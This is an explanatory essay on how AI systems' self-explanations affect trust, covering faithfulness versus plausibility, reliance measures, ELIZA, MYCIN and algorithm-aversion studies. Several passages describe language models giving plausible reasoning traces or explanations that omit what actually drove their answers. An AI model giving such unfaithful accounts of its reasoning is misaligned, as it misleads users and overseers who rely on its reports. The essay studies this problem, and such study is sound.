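# How AI systems' explanations of themselves shape whether people treat them as tools, collaborators or oracles

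## What a self-explanation is and how its effect on trust is measured

A self-explanation is anything an AI system outputs about why it gave an answer or took an action, or about what the system is and can do. Examples include a chatbot's reasons for recommending one mortgage over another and a coding program's report of which file it changed and what was wrong with the old version. People read these statements and then accept the answer, look for a second opinion, or leave the decision entirely to the system.

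Programs that explain themselves are older than today's chatbots. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a first generation of such programs in the 1970s and 1980s, which put their own goals and strategies into words. These programs worked from explicit rules, so they could explain themselves by quoting those rules.

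Most systems that people now talk to are large language models, which have no such rules to quote. Developers train these models on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to give answers that people find helpful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots of this type, and "agents" are versions that can also run other programs or edit files. When such a model explains an answer, the explanation is also generated text, and nothing about how the model generates it guarantees that it describes how the model produced the answer.

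### Kinds of self-explanation

A post-hoc explanation consists of reasons that the model generates after its answer, to justify it. Suppose someone asks which of two vacuum cleaners to buy, then asks why the model chose the one it did, and it replies that this one is quieter and takes cheaper bags. Those features may have determined the recommendation, but the model could probably have made an equally reasonable case for the other one.

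A model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to this feature of the Claude models, the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It first works through the divisions (1071 divided by 462 leaves 147, 462 divided by 147 leaves 21, and 21 goes into 147 exactly) and then answers 21. Users usually see a summary of the trace. According to Anthropic, a different model writes that summary, no setting returns the raw trace, and the newest models show no reasoning text by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary. OpenAI makes the raw trace available for its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not for the models it hosts, at least for now, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought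 in gpt-oss*. Displayed reasoning can therefore be incomplete, because the trace may leave out what produced the answer and the summary may leave out part of the trace.

Statements of confidence, such as "I'm fairly sure applications close on Friday, but check the notice", are shorter and much more common. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of recorded chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026) separate uncertainty cues (hedges, stated limits) from confidence cues (strong assertions of certainty). They point out that hedging is a way of writing. A hedge does not show that the system is more likely to be wrong.

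Agents also describe their own actions. In a sample progress update in the Anthropic guide, the model reports that the code for retrying a login never renews an expired token, and that it is now editing the file to fix this. Unlike reasons, such descriptions can be checked directly, because a user who doubts the report can open the file.

Finally, a system may describe what it is, as in "I am a language model and I can't see your medical records." Users have little besides the developer's documentation to check this against. The description can overstate or understate the system's abilities.

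### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer or action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In one of its examples, a developer adds a separate component to a model that only writes explanations, and trains it on explanations that people wrote. The component learns what a good reason sounds like, but nothing in that training connects its output to the model's decision.

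A language model has no separate component for explaining itself, but its explanations can still differ from what caused its answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model is asked whether he wanted to be helpful or to take credit. It picks "helpful" and explains that staying late is generous. When the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late, the model switches to "take credit". Nothing else in the question changed, so the word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy. If the explanation leaves it out, readers may find the model's reasons sensible but will learn nothing about why the answer changed.

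This gives a test that a program can run by inserting a word, then recording whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two records over a large set of questions. A model that mentions every inserted word scores zero, and so does one that mentions none. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the test observes influence only from outside the model, one inserted factor at a time, so it cannot show what else drove the answer.

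There is some reason to expect language models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences could work against faithfulness. People judge the explanation they read and can't see the computation behind it. This is a conjecture about the cause, but later experiments have found reasoning traces that omit what influenced the answer.

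Readers can't be expected to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need one. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. For them, the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

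Their thought experiment shows that an explanation can improve people's reliance on a system without being faithful, so a good result with users is no evidence of faithfulness. In it, a system highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its verdict rested on. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when the verdict is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust verdicts with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is fabricated. Presumably some faithful explanations also fail to help users, because they go unread or mislead people who lack the background to follow them.

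### Tool, collaborator, oracle

An explanation's effect on a reader also depends on what the reader is using the system for. The system can have three roles, which are easiest to tell apart by who sets the goal, who checks the work and who decides.

| | Tool | Collaborator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user, often down to the steps | The user, but the system may object or propose another | The user asks the question; the system settles what counts |
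| Who checks | The user | Each checks the other | Nobody, or the user at a glance |
| Who decides | The user | The user, after weighing the system's reasons | In effect, the system |

Suppose a homeowner's fourteen-year-old boiler has broken down and she consults a chatbot. If she treats it as a tool, she asks for the price of a new boiler of the same size and the likely yearly saving on gas, with the arithmetic shown, and she checks the arithmetic. If she treats it as a collaborator, she pastes in the repair quote and last year's bills, says she is inclined to repair, and asks what she has overlooked. If she treats it as an oracle, she just asks "Repair or replace?" and calls the installer with whatever answer it gives. The chatbot might give the same four sentences of reasons each time. She would verify them in the first case and respond to them as an argument in the second. In the third,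 they may have no effect, or they may make her more willing to accept the verdict.

These descriptions concern how the user behaves. Researchers on teamwork have instead asked what a machine must do to count as a collaborator. The rules that Mueller and colleagues collect from that literature require the machine to be predictable and directable, to signal its status and intentions, and to be able to negotiate over goals. Many systems that don't meet these requirements still have users who treat them as colleagues.

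The same person moves between the roles, sometimes within an hour. The best-documented case is software development. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) studied how developers instruct coding agents, using 91 files of standing rules from one large technology company, interviews with 15 experienced engineers there, and 1,000 prompts to a separate rapid-prototyping tool. Some of the standing rules dictate each step, as one would with a tool, while others tell the agent to challenge a poor request and propose something better, as a collaborator would.

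Dong and colleagues propose that perceived expertise explains part of this. Developers who feel they know less than the agent tend to treat it as a partner, while those who feel they know much more treat it as a tool, or at best a junior partner. The prototyping prompts, some written by hobbyists, often described the agent as an expert ("You are the best UI designer"). An experienced engineer in the interviews, by contrast, called AI "more of a tool" and would not leave the strategic thinking to it.

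The pattern is believable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody asked the prototypers how expert they felt, and the two groups were doing different work. Users who tell a model that it is a brilliant designer may only be trying to get better output, which would mean they are treating it as a tool. That account also counts a tutor or expert to whom the user defers as a "partner", which is closer to an oracle under the definitions above.

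A second study from the same year supports the idea in part. Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025), in *AI in Software Engineering*, revisited interviews with 38 programmers. About four in five described AI as a machine, software or a tool. The rest used human terms, with less experienced programmers tending towards "teacher" or "expert" and experienced ones towards "intern" or "junior engineer". In a later survey of 102 people, 70 called AI an assistant and 69 called it a tool, so many must have chosen both. Years of coding did not correlate significantly with the roles people chose. That doesn't refute the expertise account, because having fewer years of experience is not the same as feeling outclassed by the agent, but the account still hasn't been tested directly.

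The role people assign to an AI seems to affect how they respond when it fails. In the interviews, Zakharov and colleagues found that programmers who saw the AI as a tool held it to stricter standards, and were more willing to stop using it when it fell short, than those who saw it as a teammate.

Researchers rarely ask participants whether they see the system as a tool, a collaborator or an oracle. They usually count how often participants accept its answers, but someone may accept most answers either because they treat the system as an oracle or because they have checked every answer and found it sound.

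### Trust and reliance

The distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. The standard statement of it is in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, such as engaging the autopilot instead of flying by hand, or accepting an answer instead of rejecting it.

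Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier findings that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. Still, trust and reliance usually rise and fall together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions by how much trust they had last reported. Across the task settings, acceptance of wrong advice rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejection of right advice fell with it (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations are based on averages over groups of decisions, which track trust more closely than individual decisions do.

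In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The remedy for both errors is calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability on the matter at hand, so increasing trust helps only people who had too little.

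Lee and See's review also helps explain why a self-explanation might raise trust. It sorts the grounds for trust into performance (how well the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A track record gives evidence of performance, while an explanation mostly gives evidence of process, or appears to. People tend to trust a system whose workings they can follow and find suitable, so an explanation can raise trust before the user has seen any results, whether or not it is faithful.

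### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Researchers measure reliance by giving people questions with known answers and having the system advise on each. The two most important rates are how often people accept the system's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A third rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

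In an invented example, a system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. One group of users sees only the answers. A second group also sees a fluent paragraph of reasons, equally polished whether the answer is right or wrong. A third sees the answers with the working laid out so that anyone who looks can spot a mistake. Everyone rates their trust from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average user in each group.

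| | Answer only | Fluent reasons | Checkable working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8 of 64 (12.5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 72 (5.6%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.88 |

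The fluent reasons raise trust by a full point, and users accept more of everything. They have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last row puts a number on this with a formula from signal detection theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right answers accepted and F is the share of wrong answers accepted. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 40% becomes −0.25. A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0. The score, z(H) − z(F), is 0.78 both with answers alone (0.524 + 0.253) and with fluent reasons (1.036 − 0.253). The criterion, meaning how readily the user accepts an answer, changed between the two conditions.

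The checkable working doesn't change the trust rating, but it more than doubles discrimination. Researchers who measured only trust would have chosen the wrong explanation.

The fluent reasons do, however, raise the number of answers each user handles correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one, from 68 to 76. Most of the system's answers are right, so a greater readiness to accept them helps more often than it hurts. Each user accepts twelve more right answers and four more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily might with a drug dose, the users are worse off. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance in these terms, as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

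Experiments have produced this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose overall, but the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

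The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on the user's behaviour, so it isn't enough on its own to compare studies of systems with different error rates. Suppose the invented system had got only 50 of its 100 answers right, and users with no explanation still accepted 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They would accept 35 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the share would rise from 12.5% to 36%.

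Acceptance rates can also overstate the system's influence, since people often agree with an answer they had already reached. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the person's first judgment differed from the AI's, which made up about a third of all cases across ten datasets ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These results suggest that people more often relied on the AI too little than too much, and that they had trouble telling when it was right. This is evidence against the assumption that people believe whatever a computer tells them, although the tasks were mostly narrow yes-or-no judgments, very different from an open conversation with a chatbot.

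Outside the laboratory, researchers usually don't know which of a chatbot's answers are correct. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label 368,644 replies that people had typed after a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them the user disputed the answer or asked for support for it, and in the rest the user carried on. Those who carried on may have believed the answer, looked it up in another window or stopped caring. The transcripts also don't show which answers were correct, so they show how often people pushed back but not whether the answers they challenged were incorrect.

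Overreliance is even harder to measure for moral and personal advice, because there may be no single right answer to score against. Researchers can measure how much advice changes people's judgments by comparing those who received it with those who did not, but this comparison can't show whether the recipients relied on it too much.

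## ELIZA and MYCIN: two early programs and what explaining them did

Some users credited ELIZA with understanding even though it could not explain itself. MYCIN could list the exact rules behind its questions and conclusions, but physicians never used it in routine care. Nobody counted how often people accepted correct or incorrect output from either program. The evidence about ELIZA's users is anecdotal, and the evidence for MYCIN is a survey of what physicians thought they would want.

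### How ELIZA produced a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA to hold typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that he chose this setting because a therapist can get away with appearing to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

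ELIZA scans each sentence for keywords. Each keyword has a list of templates, and each template has a list of stock phrases for building a reply. Suppose the user types "You are very helpful." The program first replaces "you" with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". The only keyword is "you". Its first template requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The next requires only "I are", with anything before or after, so it matches, leaving "very helpful". The program attaches this to a stock phrase and types "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time that template matches, the program uses the next phrase on the list, which makes the repetition harder to notice.

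None of these steps depends on what "helpful" means. If the program finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or brings up one of the user's earlier remarks. It doesn't interpret questions either, and "what", "how" and "when" can all trigger the reply "Why do you ask". A user who asked ELIZA how it had arrived at a remark would not have got an explanation.

### What its users made of it

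Weizenbaum reported that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many. His most famous anecdote, from the follow-up paper *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage quoted in David Berry's blog post *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Eliza Archaeology, 2024).

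Wanting privacy while typing to ELIZA is thin evidence of delusion. Someone may want to type personal things in private, as in a diary, without believing that the machine understands them. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role. The replies quickly got worse when they stepped out of it. Some users who seemed to believe that ELIZA understood them may have been following his instructions. The published sample conversation is not a plain record either. Berry found differing versions and hand-edited pages in the MIT archives, and thinks Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

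Weizenbaum thought the illusion of understanding worked mainly because users attributed background knowledge, insight and reasoning to ELIZA and interpreted its replies accordingly. An odd reply may even raise a user's opinion of the program if the user can find a clever reason for it, but the impression can collapse when the excuses become too elaborate.

Weizenbaum expected an explanation of the program to have the same effect. His 1966 paper opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once someone explains a program plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum published the details of ELIZA partly to cause this change of view.

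Weizenbaum never tested the claim, and the story about his secretary neither confirms nor refutes it. She knew that she was typing to a program, but nobody recorded whether she knew about the templates, and his claim is about people who do. It is also about how intelligent the program seems, and people could well come to think it less intelligent and still enjoy confiding in it.

Weizenbaum worried that users under the illusion that a program understood them would also credit it with judgment, and believe what a computer printed when they had important decisions to make. He wanted later programs to reveal their misunderstandings rather than conceal them as DOCTOR did. In an example from his 1967 version of ELIZA, a user supplies area formulas for a circle, a sphere and a square, gives the radius of a ball as 10 and asks for its area. The program has no record of what a ball is, so it types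 that assuming a ball is a circle is consistent, and asks whether to go on. When the user types "no", it proposes a sphere. The user types "yes", and it prints 1256.6359.

This self-explanation does some good because it shows the user the wrong assumption before they have an answer to accept. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people and machines interpret and misinterpret each other, not as a chatbot. ELIZA's fame obscured that purpose.

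### MYCIN's rules, and the WHY and HOW commands

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Physicians often have to start treatment before the laboratory identifies the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete evidence. According to the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the opening screen in 1978 described it as a program "designed to advise you" on therapy.

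MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules written with experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give Rule 9 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977): if the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

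William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, warned against reading its certainty factors as probabilities, which a physician could easily do because the two look alike. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he pointed out that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed likelihood with costs and benefits. A high number could partly reflect how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment.

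MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could help establish the organism's identity. When a rule depended on an unknown fact, MYCIN made finding that fact a new goal, and either tried further rules or asked the physician. It kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried, and the reason for each failure.

The WHY and HOW commands read from this record. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN has asked fourteen questions about a patient with an unidentified organism in a blood culture. It then asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY.

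MYCIN states how it has interpreted the command, then displays its current goal, to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rest of Rule 37. Under this rule, if the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

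The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN moves one step up the chain, explaining that the category matters because Rule 3 uses it to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the finding about oxygen, it cites Rule 27, which gave .8 for that finding and .2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen. When asked how it established the staining result, it prints "You said so", with the number of the question. A physician who had mistyped a laboratory result could catch the mistake there.

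Physicians could also ask about things MYCIN had not done. In one of Clancey's examples, the user asks whether MYCIN considered that the patient might be taking steroids. MYCIN identifies the rule that would have used this fact and reports that the relevant condition was already false. When the user asks a further question, it displays the rule that had excluded steroids.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful without any training for accuracy, because the program generated them from the same stored rules that produced its conclusions. A translation routine turned each rule's code into English, using set wording for each of about 60 building blocks.

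### Good advice, and a demand for reasons

MYCIN's explanations would have mattered little if its advice had been poor. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions with those of physicians. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

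| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five infectious disease faculty | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
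| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. It came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and ten cases are too few to call it better. It also used drugs more sparingly than the physicians who had treated the patients. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

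The evaluators saw MYCIN's prescriptions but not its explanations, so the study can't show whether WHY and HOW helped anyone. But one case shows why a physician might want reasons. MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the evaluators had. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. When specialists are evenly split, a physician has no agreed answer to defer to and has to weigh the arguments.

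In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they would require of a computer consultant. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 had not, and came from a group of 149 faculty and local physicians who had received the questionnaire. Respondents rated 15 possible requirements on a scale that the researchers scored from −2 to +2.

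The ability to explain decisions about diagnosis and treatment scored highest, at 1.42. Being available at any time and place came second, at 1.14. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was very accurate.

These numbers don't show that physicians valued explanation above accuracy, because the questionnaire did not have them choose between the two. It had an item about never being wrong, which no human consultant can promise either, but none about being right most of the time. A physician could reject perfection as a requirement and still insist on a good track record. The survey also recorded what people said they wanted before they had to use such a system in their daily work.

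The survey is better evidence about the role respondents wanted a consultation system to play. They gave their lowest score, −0.80, to the idea that such a system should become the standard for acceptable medical practice, and they preferred programs that assist physicians to programs that take over their work, so they did not want an oracle. Teach and Shortliffe thought respondents wanted something as much like a human consultant as possible, which is close to a collaborator, and recommended that such a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Persuasiveness was a fairly safe goal for a program like MYCIN, whose explanations came from its rules, but it is riskier for a system that can produce persuasive reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

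### Why physicians never used it routinely

MYCIN never reached the clinic, although it could explain itself and physicians put explanation first. Its builders decided against introducing it because they expected physicians to reject it for "mundane reasons", according to their own account in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the 1984 book *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe. Physicians didn't try MYCIN and turn it down, so its failure to reach the clinic is weak evidence that explanations don't matter in practice.

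Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. They couldn't enter an important fact until MYCIN asked for it. On a busy day, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, funding for more medical knowledge was hard to get, and the researchers wanted to move on to new problems. Active work stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's knowledge obsolete.

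The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, supports this account. The group designed it to advise on cancer chemotherapy and to fit the clinic's routine. Physicians spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen laid out like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. The Stanford oncology clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. The medical task was also different, so the comparison is imperfect, but convenience was clearly a large part of what MYCIN had lacked.

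This evidence does not show whether explanation worked. MYCIN's builders believed throughout the 1970s that it was crucial for acceptance, but they admitted that they could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic, and they never ran one for MYCIN.

### What a faithful recital left out

Clancey found a weakness in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. Under one of the rules, a child under eight should not get the antibiotic tetracycline, because the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Neither fact is in the rule, so MYCIN could not give them however many times a user asked WHY. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that three months after joining the project, he wrote an essay about why this rule was so hard to understand.

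An experienced physician can supply the missing reason, but a student who can't will have trouble judging when to make an exception, such as when the infection is life-threatening and nothing else is likely to work.

The order of MYCIN's questions raised a similar problem, because it often depended on which rule someone had entered first. A physician who saw the program ask about alcoholism before steroids might suppose that it was following a diagnostic strategy. When the order came from rule entry, a completely faithful explanation of it would have taught a student nothing about medicine.

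Clancey observed that physicians often couldn't justify rules they followed every day, or did so slowly and tentatively enough that they were clearly not describing steps they had gone through. He therefore did not think the experts had simply neglected to write their reasons down. He also noted that a satisfying reason need not be true. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research had discredited that explanation, but it still helped them remember the rule.

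To show what was missing, Clancey described a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium, Clancey's program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. A student would learn far more from this than from the rule. But MYCIN had applied the association between alcoholism and the bacterium without using the account of infection, so the better explanation justified the rule but didn't describe how MYCIN had reached its diagnosis.

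Today's chatbots have the opposite strengths to MYCIN's. A chatbot asked why a young child shouldn't take tetracycline will probably mention teeth and bones at once, which is the reason Clancey found missing from MYCIN, but it doesn't get that reason from a stored rule. A physician who doubted one of MYCIN's conclusions could use HOW to trace it to a numbered rule, which the developers could correct, or to an answer the physician had typed. Someone who doubts the chatbot can usefully look up whether tetracycline discolours teeth, but that only checks the claim about the drug and doesn't show what produced the advice.

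## Trust lost after failure: a target-detection experiment and the Dutch benefits risk score

Unlike MYCIN, many systems give users no rules to trace. A common claim is that people trust such systems blindly until they fail and then reject them altogether, because nobody can see how they work.

The claim could be partly right. People might start with only moderate trust and still overreact to a mistake, or they might overreact for reasons unrelated to opacity. Researchers have measured trust in automated aids and forecasting models before and after errors. The Dutch tax authorities' risk score for childcare benefits is a real case of a system its own users could not interpret. This evidence is about trust and reliance, and only indirectly about whether people treated these systems as tools, collaborators or oracles.

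### An aid for spotting a hidden soldier

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran experiments in which people looked at 200 slides of terrain and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid, described as a "contrast detector", also classified each slide. The detector was hypothetical, and the researchers set its error rate. For some participants it made half as many errors as people in the first experiment, and for others twice as many. Mueller and colleagues summarise the design in their literature review.

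The instructions explained in general terms how the detector worked and warned that it was not always accurate. Participants rated their trust in the detector after reading the instructions and again after viewing the slides. Some saw the detector's result only after making their own decision. In the third experiment, participants also learned after 100 slides how well the detector had performed so far.

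Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted even the version that made half as many errors, and relied more on themselves. They still rated the better aid as more trustworthy than the worse one. But many of them would have found more soldiers by following the better aid, so they relied on it too little.

The exception was participants whom Dzindolet and colleagues had told why the aid might err. They trusted and relied on the aid more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

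Users might be told that the detector sometimes mistakes the shadow of a tree for a person. This makes a mistake that looked like incompetence seem understandable, but it doesn't tell them how often such mistakes happen. In a hypothetical example, a person makes 30 errors alone, 15 by always following the better aid and 60 by always following the worse one. An explanation that persuades this person to follow the aid would prevent 15 errors with the better aid but add 30 with the worse one.

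A careful user could do better by double-checking the slides with trees and accepting the system's answer on the rest, which would improve discrimination. A general rise in trust is not evidence that anyone did this.

The reason also couldn't be faithful, because the detector didn't exist and its errors had no real cause. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a fabricated explanation that helped people rely on a system correctly. In this experiment, a fabricated explanation helped people with a good aid but misled those with a bad one.

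In the experiments, participants' trust in the detector fell even though they already had a general account of how it worked and a warning that it made mistakes. Explaining why it made those mistakes kept trust up. These results are some evidence against the idea that trust collapses because a system is opaque.

### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) found a similar loss of trust when people had money at stake. They use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula. In their example, a driver is not bothered by having picked a slower route, but loses confidence in a satnav that makes the same error.

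In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well past applicants had done, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants learned that it was based on data from hundreds of past students and was "put together by thoughtful analysts".

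One group of participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count in ten further rounds, where each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer earned a dollar.

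People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task. People who had watched the model were also less likely to choose it in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

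Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance. Watching a human forecaster err did not make people less likely to choose the human.

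The table shows average confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The two groups in each row are different people.

| Task | Confidence in model: saw no forecasts | Confidence in model: saw both | Confidence in human: saw no forecasts | Confidence in human: saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, against own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| Airline passengers, first run | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
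| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Business students, against another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

People who had seen no forecasts were somewhat more confident in the model than in the human, but their ratings, between 3 and 4 out of 5, don't suggest blind trust. People who had seen the model err still had some confidence in it. In the business school tasks, it fell to about the level of their confidence in the human. Choices favored the human more strongly than the ratings did, because most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human. Participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

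Anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to do better in the business school task had good reason to think less of it, since its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average. But participants' own practice forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles, and they did not lose confidence in themselves in the same way. They lost money because they judged the model more harshly than their own forecasts, which were the only alternative.

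People's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they used the model. In the second study, the researchers varied how close a forecast had to be to earn a bonus. When the target was generous, within 20 percentiles, participants were more confident in their own forecasts and less willing to use the model, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

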